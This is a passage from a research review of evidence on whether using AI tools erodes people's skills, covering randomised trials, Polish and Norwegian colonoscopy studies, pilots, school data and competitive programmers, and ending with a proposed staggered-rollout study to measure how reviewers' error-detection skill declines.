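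The results seem to depend on whether AI does the work that would have prepared people for the test. In the fractions experiments, people learned by solving problems, but the chatbot solved the problems for them. Shen and Tamkin's programmers would have learned debugging by fixing errors, but the assistant often prevented the errors or fixed them itself. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, AI could write the essay, but the test measured knowledge of the topic. Students with AI spent slightly less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and most used the AI to explain concepts.

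This explanation came after the results, and it needs a trial designed to test it. Some evidence in Contractor and Reyes's trial supports it, since the students who had AI write for them lost their advantage within a week. But these students made up only 9% of the AI users, probably about half a dozen people, and had chosen to use AI that way. The trial also differed from the fractions experiments in other ways. For example, students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, so they had more reason to keep trying after the AI was gone.

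### From minutes to weeks

Most of the trials that found harm tested people within minutes, so they can't distinguish a lost opportunity to learn from a brief slump in motivation after losing the AI. Fan reports that in Barcaui (2025), 120 students studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. A slump in motivation is unlikely to last six weeks, and students had no reason to revise for a test they didn't expect.

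The 45-day score doesn't show whether the chatbot users learned less initially or forgot faster. The difference would matter to an employer, who could address weaker initial learning by changing the training, and faster forgetting by offering regular refreshers. To tell the two apart, researchers could test a randomly chosen half of each group immediately and the other half after 45 days. Testing everyone twice would be less reliable because the first test is itself practice.

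### The trials side by side

In the table, "SD" means standard deviations, and the results compare unaided scores.

| Trial and people | Task | Compared with | Delay before test | Result for AI users | Did it test error detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment: 354 adults | Fractions | Practice without AI | None | 57% against 74%, inflated by exclusions | No |
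| Second experiment: 667 adults | Fractions | Practice without AI | None | 71% against 77% | No |
| Third experiment: 201 adults | Reading questions | Practice without AI | None | 76% against 89% | No |
| Maier and colleagues: 704 adults | Fractions | Practice without AI | None | 62% against 65%, not significant; about 66% with feedback | No |
| Shen and Tamkin: 52 programmers | Learning a library | Coding by hand | None | 0.74 SD lower | Partly, through debugging questions |
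| Balepur and colleagues: 54 students | Building a web page with an agent | A limited chatbot | None | More than 0.8 SD lower on understanding their own code | No |
| Bastani and colleagues: nearly 1,000 students | School mathematics | Practice without AI | Exam after practice | 17% lower; no detectable loss with guarded tutor | No |
| Contractor and Reyes: 211 students | Learning a topic and writing an essay | Ordinary sources | None and one week | 0.28 SD higher, then 0.21 SD higher | No |
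| Li and colleagues: 7,200 students | University courses | Same kind of course without the new tool | Course exams | 0.32 SD higher | No |
| Barcaui: 120 students | Coursework | Traditional study | 45 days | 11 points lower | No |
| Karny and colleagues | Series of decisions | Work without AI | After AI use | No loss detected | No |

### What random assignment can't settle

Random assignment deals with the confounds that make the colonoscopy study and the Chinese school data hard to interpret. If the AI group does worse in a well-run trial, the AI tool is the likely cause, at least for those people and that task. The six-point gap in the second fractions experiment is therefore better evidence of the tool's effect than the 13-point gap between hint users and people who ignored the chatbot.

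Researchers in these trials randomly assign the tool, but people then decide how to use it, so randomisation can establish only the tool's effect. Fan distinguishes the kind of help a system offers from how much of the thinking the person does. Someone can click through hints without reading them, and someone else can work out why a ready-made answer is right. Trials can therefore show that one tool leads to better learning than another. People may learn less because they think less, which is a plausible explanation, but none of these trials tested it directly.

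These trials mostly compare AI users with people who practise in another way, so they measure losses relative to that other practice. In the fractions experiments, for example, the problems before and after practice were not equally difficult, so a lower score afterwards doesn't show that anyone became worse at fractions. Because Balepur and colleagues had no group without AI, their result shows only that an agent left students with less understanding than a limited chatbot did.

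Most of the participants were learning something, so the trials are better evidence about never-skilling than about deskilling. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had experience, but they were beginners with the library. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of experienced professionals by Autor and colleagues (2026). Senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. The seniors' result is the opposite of what deskilling predicts, though it concerns drafting, and seniors who already know what a good patent looks like may be unusually well placed to learn from an AI's draft.

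None of these trials followed people through years of AI use, and a week-long trial can't show whether a small loss would level off or grow. Multiplying a loss measured after 15 minutes by the number of hours in a career could overstate the harm, because people may adapt and can only lose so much. But a small loss could still become serious if each day's missed practice makes the next day's work harder to do alone.

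Almost all the tests asked people to solve problems or recall facts, whereas a reviewer has to notice that someone else's answer is wrong. For oversight, this is the largest gap in the evidence. The abilities overlap, since a person who can work out the right answer can compare it with the one on the screen. But a reviewer can sometimes spot an impossible result without being able to calculate the correct one, and a good problem-solver may accept a mistake that is fluently written. Doing worse on fraction problems is therefore only indirect evidence of becoming worse at catching an AI's errors.

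Other experiments test how people handle wrong AI output, but usually while people still have the AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 758 knowledge workers doing realistic consulting tasks. On a problem the researchers chose because the AI would handle it badly, people with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right solution than people without it. This shows that AI can mislead capable people, but not that using it had weakened their judgment.

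In a four-week fact-checking study by Rani and colleagues, which Trattner summarises, people discussed claims with an AI and also judged new ones without it. They judged claims better with the AI's help, but over the four weeks they became less accurate at judging new claims straight after using it. Using AI could have weakened their ability to spot falsehoods, but no group went without AI for the four weeks, so boredom or harder claims could also explain the decline.

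## What workplaces and schools show after AI arrives

Few of the trials tested experienced professionals, and none followed people through years of AI use. Hospitals, airlines and schools have records that cover longer periods of ordinary work, and some include how people performed without the tool. But nobody assigned AI to these people at random, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain changes in their scores.

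### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported the fall in adenoma detection that started much of the debate about deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence in its literature search that clinicians lose skill after using AI. The colonoscopy study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, the centres began using a tool that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

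The main comparison includes only examinations done without AI. In roughly the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In a similar period afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The centres were in a trial that randomised whether the AI tool was on or off on a given day after it arrived, but not which doctors started to use AI or when. All 19 doctors went from working without AI to working with it on some days, so the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% comes from a before-and-after comparison. This comparison can't establish that AI caused the fall, though Lenharo writes that the study shows "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities".

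The random schedule allows a fair comparison between days with AI and days without it. After the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations with AI, about 3 percentage points more than without it. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 points lower to 7.5 points higher, so chance could explain the difference. Because the same doctors worked on both kinds of day, the comparison measures how much the tool helped on the day, not how months of exposure affected them.

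Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may therefore have overstated the benefits of AI. If using AI on some days makes doctors worse on the others, comparing the two kinds of day makes AI look more helpful than it is. But detection would also have fallen on both kinds of day if patients had fewer adenomas or doctors were more rushed.

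### Explanations other than lost skill

Outside experts urged caution as soon as the study came out. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that other factors might have influenced the findings.

Differences in the patients' age and sex between the two periods explain little of the fall in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone could have lowered the overall rate by 6 percentage points only if the share of older patients had dropped by about 29 points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, which suggests a much smaller change. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised detection slightly, because men have more adenomas. After adjustment for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of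 finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI (95% interval 11% to 47%).

The reason for the examination could matter more, and the centres had no record of it for 37% of patients. The adjustment put these patients in the same category as people under surveillance, many of whom have had growths before. In a Norwegian study of similar examinations, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of surveillance patients, compared with 30% of patients with symptoms. If the mix of reasons changed among the Polish patients with no recorded reason, that could have changed the detection rate, and the adjustment would not have corrected for it.

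Workload is harder to rule out as an explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the tool arrived, and the centres used the free capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The second figure excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived, so the real increase was probably larger. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and people from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

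AI could also have lowered detection without any loss of skill, if doctors paid less attention on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who regularly use AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when deciding without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. Doctors with almost three decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, so if AI did cause the fall, reduced attention is a more likely explanation than lost knowledge. Reduced attention would be just as bad for patients, but doctors might recover from it much faster.

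Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but the result depends heavily on a few doctors. The share of examinations in which the five female doctors found adenomas fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the share for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women performed about a quarter of the examinations but account for about two thirds of the shortfall. Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and only from 21.7% to 20.9% at another. The interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points was calculated as if every examination were independent, so it is probably too narrow if the change varied this much between doctors.

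The two measures that did not fall significantly do little to weaken the main result, because neither confidence interval excludes a loss that would matter to patients. The number of adenomas per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, as in the main result, with an interval from a rise of 0.01 to a fall of 0.24. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but its interval includes a fall of 0.03, or about half.

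The study comes closer to measuring oversight than the trials on fractions or essays, because a doctor who can find adenomas alone can also find those that the AI misses. But it doesn't provide a d′, because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma and the study gives no false-alarm rate.

### A Norwegian study that took the AI away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the study, which the researchers call a trial, wasn't randomised.

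| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection differed significantly before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the change runs from about 5 points lower to 2 points higher. That range just excludes a loss as large as the Polish one, but a loss of 4 points would fit the data.

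The two studies may not conflict. When researchers measured their unaided detection, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once people stop using AI, which would fit the idea that AI reduces attention more than knowledge. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, while the Polish one includes adenomas of any size. Since the Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, both results are consistent with a decline only in detecting small growths.

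The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, and people who barely rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found the AI's sound signal disturbing.

The study can't rule out that AI slowed the less experienced doctors' learning. On average, the examinations in the last phase took place 17 months after those in the first, and a trainee would normally improve in that time. After allowing for differences between the doctors, their odds of finding a polyp were only 3% higher than before AI, with an interval from 21% lower to 34% higher. This figure doesn't adjust for differences between the patients, who were older in the last phase, and doctors find more polyps in older people. Without similar trainees who never used AI, the study can't show how much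 these doctors would have improved without it. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

In a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, and those who already found many adenomas improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result "a reassuring signal". The study has the same difficulty, because doctors may change over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, as Pedersen and colleagues point out.

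### Pilots, accountants and call-centre staff

Aviation has the longest record of skilled people working alongside automation. The automation in aviation studies is older and much narrower than generative AI, so the results are better evidence of which skills are vulnerable than of how fast AI might erode them.

In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), pilots' manual skills held up better than their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do. Margondai and colleagues also list situation awareness among the weaker skills and note that automation makes pilots' minds wander more. Overseeing AI depends mainly on cognitive skills like these. But the simulator study had no scores from the same pilots before they began to rely on automation, so some of the weak skills may never have been strong.

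The study of 126 airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) is better evidence about practice. Gan and Gan report that recent flying predicted manual skill better than total experience or time since flight school did. The pilots were randomly selected, which makes it less likely that only keen ones took part, but the result is still a correlation. The test also covered manual flying, which held up best in the study by Casner and colleagues, so it provides little evidence about how quickly pilots lose the ability to diagnose a fault.

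Office workers can lose skills too. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The accountants' situation is closer to the engineer's than a pilot's is, although remembering how to do a task is different from spotting a mistake in it.

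The best workplace counterexample is a study of a call centre by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), which Yao (2026) recounts in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. The centre's generative AI assistant sometimes broke down, and during these outages, staff who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned from its suggestions, or they may have had more experience by then. Faster chats aren't necessarily more accurate, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general loss of skill.

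### Comparing changes instead of levels

The Polish study would be much more convincing with a comparison group. Researchers could then use difference-in-differences, as in the earlier example of engineers who did and didn't use AI. In the table below, the first row is real and the second is invented.

| Centres | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Polish centres that introduced AI | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |
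| Similar centres that did not (invented) | 28.0% | 25.0% | −3.0 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −3.0 |

If other centres had lost 3 points over the same winter, AI would account for only half of the 6-point fall. This calculation again assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, an assumption called parallel trends. If only the centres with AI had taken extra patients from the waiting list, the calculation would wrongly attribute the effect of those patients to AI.

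Three large studies from 2026 make roughly this kind of comparison, though one study's main results are correlational. The studies cover learners rather than overseers, but they follow people for years and include tests where AI was not allowed.

### Mathematics students in the United States

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared students' results on word problems and graph problems in ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back, but a graph problem is harder to give to a chatbot because they have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If AI changed how students work, their results on word problems should have diverged from their results on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

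In 3.2 million records of how long students spent learning a topic, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The drop was 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students. There was no detectable change among the youngest pupils, who probably had less freedom to use AI. In university placement tests, students also got faster at word problems when they were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. This is good evidence that many students were using AI.

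The evidence about what students learned comes from a much smaller dataset of 6,698 answers to questions that the system picked at random in supervised placement tests. In these tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% interval 2% to 44%). In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. If students would otherwise have got 60% of the word problems right, these changes correspond to 53% under supervision and 74% without it. An employer that tested its reviewers at home could likewise see scores improve while skill declined.

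The method assumes that, without AI, students would have improved or declined equally on both kinds of problem. Study time nearly fit this assumption before ChatGPT, except that older students were slowly spending more time on word problems relative to graph problems, the opposite of what happened later. For the supervised answers, the researchers found no significant difference in trends before ChatGPT. But those data start only in mid-2020 and contain about 300 answers per quarter, spread over 66 problems, so the check could easily have missed a difference.

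Scores fell under supervision and rose without it, a pattern that Rismanchian and colleagues argue only AI explains. But the two changes could have separate causes. Students who use AI during an unsupervised test will score higher whether or not they have learned less. Supervised scores could have fallen because, for example, the pandemic weakened students' reading, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs.

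The study also can't link individual students' AI use to their later answers, because the study-time and test data come from different groups. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The supervised result makes it more plausible that AI reduced learning, but the pattern in study time is far better established.

This loss probably would not have shown up in course grades. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compared courses whose work AI could do easily with courses where it was less useful. After AI arrived, grades rose 0.04 points more in the first group, a difference that was not statistically significant, and failure rates didn't change. If AI improves coursework while students learn less, the two effects can cancel out in the grade.

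### Pupils in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) gives the full results of the study of 26,811 pupils, which compared those who adopted AI at different dates with those who never did. Six months after adoption, pupils' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had dropped from 64 to about 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20% of the average.

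The 20% fall equals 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user would do worse than about 92% of comparable non-users, a far bigger gap than in the trials. The gap is so large partly because each pupil's monthly score is an average over seven to nine subjects, which varies much less than a score in one subject. Measured against the spread of scores within a subject, the effect is about half as large. The 20% fall is close to the 17% loss that Bastani and colleagues found in their trial.

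Trends before adoption were almost identical, so the main remaining alternative explanation is that something else happened to pupils just as they took up AI. Strömberg and colleagues looked for similar falls among pupils who weren't using AI and found only five whose scores dropped by more than 20% over six months, so illness or ordinary loss of interest can't explain the result. A cause that nearly always comes with AI use, such as a first smartphone, would not show up in this check, because the pupils it affected would count as AI users. However, it would need a large effect to produce losses of this size.

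The researchers also considered whether teachers had changed their exams as more pupils used AI. On county-wide exams, which are the same at every school, they found a similar loss of about 23%. Differences in how teachers set or marked their own exams are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Losses on the entrance exams for high school and college took longer to appear, reaching 24% and 18% after about two years. We would expect this delay if AI reduced learning, because these exams cover several years of material and AI could affect only what pupils studied after adopting it. But the two-year figures depend on pupils who started using AI by mid-2023, when few in the county did, and these early users may have been unusual. The average loss among all AI users was about 7%. Because pupils take these exams only once, the researchers also could not check trends in their scores.

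About 81% of the AI users finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks, which suggests that AI was doing the work for them. The losses were concentrated among these pupils, while those who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. Pupils chose how to use AI, so this doesn't prove that doing the work themselves protected them, but the trials with hints and full answers support that explanation.

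This is the best field evidence that AI can reduce learning over months. The subjects were teenagers still learning the material, so it is relevant to whether future overseers will acquire their skills but has little bearing on whether experienced ones will lose theirs.

### Competitive programmers

Yao's subjects are more like the engineer. They are 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on short problems and enter contests. Nobody supervises them there, so they can use AI. Some also took part in international student competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person, so Yao can relate how these contestants practised to how they performed without AI.

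Yao could not observe AI use, so the study looked for likely signs of it in how people practiced. Someone who gets code from an AI should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and make fewer quick corrections. Among users who had not taken part in the supervised competitions, those who showed this pattern more strongly by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or 6% of the average gain. The association was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had taken part.

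The study depends on the assumption that the pattern reflects AI use. But someone who practises on easy problems will also solve them at the first attempt, and will probably improve more slowly even without AI. Practice shifted towards the pattern among people who joined in later years, but Yao reports that the timing doesn't clearly match the release of either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in 2021 or ChatGPT in 2022. This weakens the case that AI caused the shift. Codeforces ratings also depend on how other people perform, so an honest user may fall behind if rivals use AI in contests.

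The result was reversed in the supervised college competition. Among people who had started in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted more towards the pattern were on teams with higher scores, though the association was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that people who used AI to practise more effectively got through the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, while those who let it replace their practice did not. If so, the finalists' results can't show how AI affects programmers in general, because anyone it had seriously harmed would probably not have qualified.

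Yao compares the finalists with chess players, who improved when they trained with computers. The computer replaced the opponent, but players still had to find their own moves. A coding assistant can also solve the problem for its user, so whether people improve with one probably depends on how they use it.

### Why self-reports are weaker

Surveys can reach many more kinds of workers than these studies, but they mostly record what people think about their skills. Lenharo cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying on AI. People can worry about a loss that hasn't happened or fail to notice one that has, so these figures don't show whether skills have declined.

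Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. Margondai and colleagues report that workers who were more confident in the AI said they did less critical thinking. This may be a warning sign, but it concerns how much effort workers thought they made while the AI was helping. Someone who puts less thought into a routine email because the AI writes it well may be just as able to catch a serious mistake as before. The survey did not test workers without AI, so it cannot show whether that ability changed.

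Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially younger people, and that their habit of handing over mental work statistically accounted for the link. This is a correlation, so AI use may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. The study lacks earlier scores for the same people, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

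Repeated surveys don't solve this problem. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants were less confident that they could prove an answer correct than that it was correct, which is relevant to oversight.

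Accuracy in that study was 95.2% on the easiest of four mathematics problems and 47.8% on the hardest, so the gap isn't a decline over time. Participants could use ChatGPT, some joined or left between surveys, and no comparison group went without AI. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and say it can't support claims about cause.

People may not report their AI use accurately. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. Misreporting could also affect the Chinese study, which relied on pupils to say when they had started using AI, although its exam scores did not depend on what pupils said.

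### How the evidence compares

None of these studies measured how well people found known errors in AI output. The two colonoscopy studies come closest to measuring oversight but lack a comparison group. The two large school studies better isolate AI's effect, but their measures are less closely related to oversight. The table lists the studies that measure oversight most directly first, and orders those that are about equally direct by how well they isolate AI's effect.

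| Evidence | What the researchers measured | How directly it measures oversight | How well it isolates AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Adenomas found without AI, while doctors used it on other days | Fairly directly, but without a false-alarm rate | Weakly: no comparison centres, and workload rose sharply |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Larger polyps found before AI and after its removal | Fairly directly, but without a false-alarm rate | Weakly: fixed order and no comparison group |
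| Casner and colleagues | Pilots' manual and cognitive skills in a simulator | Partly, through diagnosis of failures | Not at all: older automation |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Closed-book exam scores before and after pupils adopted AI | Indirectly | Moderately well: similar earlier trends, but pupils chose when to start |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Supervised answers to word and graph problems | Indirectly | Moderately: AI use inferred, and few supervised answers |
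| Yao | Programmers' ratings and supervised team scores | Indirectly | Weakly: AI use inferred from practice patterns |
| Haslbeck and Hoermann | Manual flying and recent practice | Indirectly | Not at all: older automation |
| Gerlich | Critical thinking and AI use | Indirectly | Very weakly: a correlation |
| Hümmer and colleagues | Confidence and accuracy, with ChatGPT allowed | Hardly at all | Not at all: no comparison group |
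| Lee and colleagues | Workers' own accounts of their critical thinking | Hardly at all | Not at all: no measure of skill without AI |

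## What study could settle the question

No study has both tested how well experienced reviewers find planted errors before and after they start using AI and compared them with similar reviewers who had not yet started. Such a study is feasible. Its size and cost depend largely on the smallest decline in skill it has to detect, so its designers first need to know how large a decline would do harm.

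### How large a loss would matter

A company can afford some loss of skill if its reviewers could still cope when the AI checker fails. In the reserve calculation by Gan and Gan, reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes effect four periods after the checker fails. If they need a skill level of 1 throughout, they have to start at 1.372, which falls to 1.235, 1.111 and 1.000. In general,

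skill needed at the start = required skill ÷ qᴸ⁻¹

where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training helps.

Gan and Gan measure skill as the amount that training adds to a reviewer's unaided d′², so we can express this reserve as a detection rate. If reviewers must always detect at least 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, they need to detect about 60% when the checker first fails. A fall from 60% to 55% would therefore matter, even though 55% meets the minimum on the day of the test. The reserve can be smaller if outages end sooner, if trainees are about to qualify, or if checking by hand quickly restores skill. A company that can hold back all changes until the checker returns may not need a reserve.

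In Gan and Gan's simulation, companies with better checkers fund less practice, which shows how a company could sensibly let this reserve run down. Its reviewers lose 15% of their skill per period, and the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, usually for several periods in a row. The company bears the full cost of every missed error and minimises its total costs. The table shows the results for three companies that differ only in their checkers, after the checker has worked for a long time.

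| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over the long run, including outages, the company with the best checker still misses fewer errors (8.8%) than the company with the weakest checker (15.0%). During outages, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other company. A company that cares only about the total should accept the loss of skill, but one that must never fall below a certain detection rate should not. Guaranteeing at least 50% detection at all times would raise the best-checker company's costs by about 15%. The company could also tell reviewers to flag more during an outage. If they accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, they would detect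 50.6% of errors at the start of the outage.

These percentages are illustrative, and the direction of the effect depends on the company's circumstances. Improving a weak checker can make skill more valuable if the company requires a false alarm rate below about 2.3%.

For example, suppose untrained reviewers have a d′² of 0.25, and that training and a weak checker each add 1. At a 5% false-alarm rate, training raises detection by 17 percentage points without the checker and by 14 with it. At a 1% rate, training adds 8 points without the checker and 9 with it. At the stricter limit, the first piece of evidence moves many errors closer to the threshold but not over it, so the second piece gets more errors over it. In this model, training can't add more with the checker than without it if the checker and the evidence open to anyone are already enough to detect half the errors.

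Real tools could also make skill more valuable in ways the model leaves out, for instance by producing warnings that only an expert can interpret. An employer can test for this by measuring whether the checker adds more to d′² for skilled reviewers than for unskilled ones.

A study could reasonably aim to detect the loss that reviewers at the middle company would suffer in one period without practice or training. They have 2.46 units of skill and would lose 15% of it, or 0.37 units. Their detection rate would drop from 50% to about 45%, so they would miss about one more error in every 20. The model's periods have no set length, and one purpose of the study is to measure how fast people actually lose skill.

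### Building the study

Gan and Gan propose a staggered rollout, in which teams get an AI tool on different dates, in random order. Before anyone gets the tool, every engineer takes an unaided test with planted errors. This first test lets researchers distinguish people who lost the skill from people who never had it.

Researchers should randomise whole teams, because one engineer's AI use can affect teammates' skills. Randomising the order of the teams prevents keen or struggling teams from choosing to go first, which would make it hard to separate the effect of AI from differences between the teams.

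Teams still waiting to start using AI take the same tests on the same days as teams already using it, so comparing them removes the effect of anything that changes for everyone. In this invented example, the company's software becomes harder to review, so the number of errors engineers catch falls by half an error each year, whether or not they use AI. Using AI lowers that number by one more error in the first year and by a further half an error in the second.

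| Teams | Before the rollout | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI from the start of year 1 | 15.0 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| AI from the start of year 2 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 |
| Still waiting | 15.0 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

After two years, the first teams to get AI catch 2.5 fewer errors than they did at the start, but only 1.5 fewer than the teams still waiting for it. The effect of AI is the 1.5 difference between the groups. The Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues had no equivalent of the waiting teams, so it could not separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period.

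AI is still lowering the scores of teams that already use it, so they are a poor comparison for teams that have just started. In the second year, the second group's score falls by 1.5 errors and the first group's falls by 1.0. Comparing the two would suggest that a year of AI use lowers scores by half an error, when the true effect is one error. The analysis should therefore compare each group only with teams that are still waiting to start.

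Random assignment determines who has the tool, but not how much practice each engineer loses. The study also needs logs of how often each engineer writes code, diagnoses a fault or reviews a change without AI, and whether they find out if they were right. These logs can also reveal engineers who ignore the tool, and engineers still waiting for it who secretly use another. Fan recommends recording separately who planned, produced, monitored, verified and corrected each piece of work. Verification and correction matter most for overseers.

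Software that sorts such logs needs checking too. In a pilot, Fan classified 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by their first verb. Two people who read a sample of the full descriptions agreed well with each other, but only moderately with the verb method. If software labels "fix the login page" as practice when the engineer only pasted the request into an AI tool, the study will underestimate how much practice people have lost.

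Everyone then takes another unaided test every six months, on new cases that share enough errors with earlier tests to make the scores comparable. Some engineers, chosen at random, should work without AI for a few days before a test. If they do much better than the others, part of the apparent loss was a temporary slump after losing the tool. Paying for correct answers would reduce differences in effort.

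The tests can prevent the loss that researchers are looking for. Trattner points out that the tests give even a no-practice group some practice. An engineer who checks 200 cases by hand twice a year might do more unaided reviewing in the tests than on the job. To measure this effect, researchers can randomly choose some engineers to take only the first and last tests.

A second random assignment can show whether lost practice caused a decline. Half the teams in each group would keep practising, perhaps by spending one day a week finding and repairing faults without AI and then learning what they missed. If AI lowers scores only in teams without this practice, lost practice is the likely cause. If scores fall just as much in both, the cause may be something else, such as lower motivation, or the practice may be the wrong kind. Teams still waiting for AI need the same random split, because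 a day of practice may help anyone. Gan and Gan also warn that equal hours of training don't guarantee equal learning, so the researchers have to check what teams learned as well as whether they attended.

This second comparison can also continue after the last team gets AI, when no waiting group is left. It could therefore run for many years, but from then on it would measure only the effect of maintained practice among AI users.

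### Measuring how fast skill disappears

Repeated scores can also provide the rate of loss that the reserve calculation needs. Gan and Gan use the relation

next score = q × previous score + gains from practice and training

where the scores are d′² minus the baseline for untrained people. If reviewers who get no practice fall from 2.46 to 2.09, then q is 0.85 and they lose 15% per period. To estimate q for a whole group, researchers fit this relation to everyone's scores and their recorded practice.

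Errors in the test scores make q look too small, because of regression to the mean. Suppose reviewers' true skill has a standard deviation of 1, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. The estimated q shrinks in proportion to the share of variation in the first scores that is real, so a true value of 0.85 becomes

0.85 × 1² ÷ (1² + 0.8²) = 0.52

Reviewers would appear to lose 48% of their skill per period instead of 15%, and a company might spend far too much on retraining as a result.

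Researchers can solve this problem by scoring the first test as two separate halves, A and B. Luck on one half is unrelated to luck on the other, so they vary together only because of real skill. Researchers then divide the covariance (a measure of how much two quantities vary together) between the next score and half B by the covariance between halves A and B. In the example, this gives 0.85 ÷ 1, which is the true value. If the tests are three periods apart, the same method estimates q³, about 0.61, and its cube root is again 0.85.

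The estimated benefit of practice may also be too high, because people who choose to practise may be learning in other ways too. Randomly assigning people to maintained practice avoids this.

### How many people the study needs

With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, one person's d′² has a standard error of about 0.8, more than twice the target loss of 0.37. A study therefore has to average over many engineers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, it needs

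2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 ÷ 0.37)² ≈ 74 people in each group

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The calculation includes only test error, so it assumes all engineers are equally skilled.

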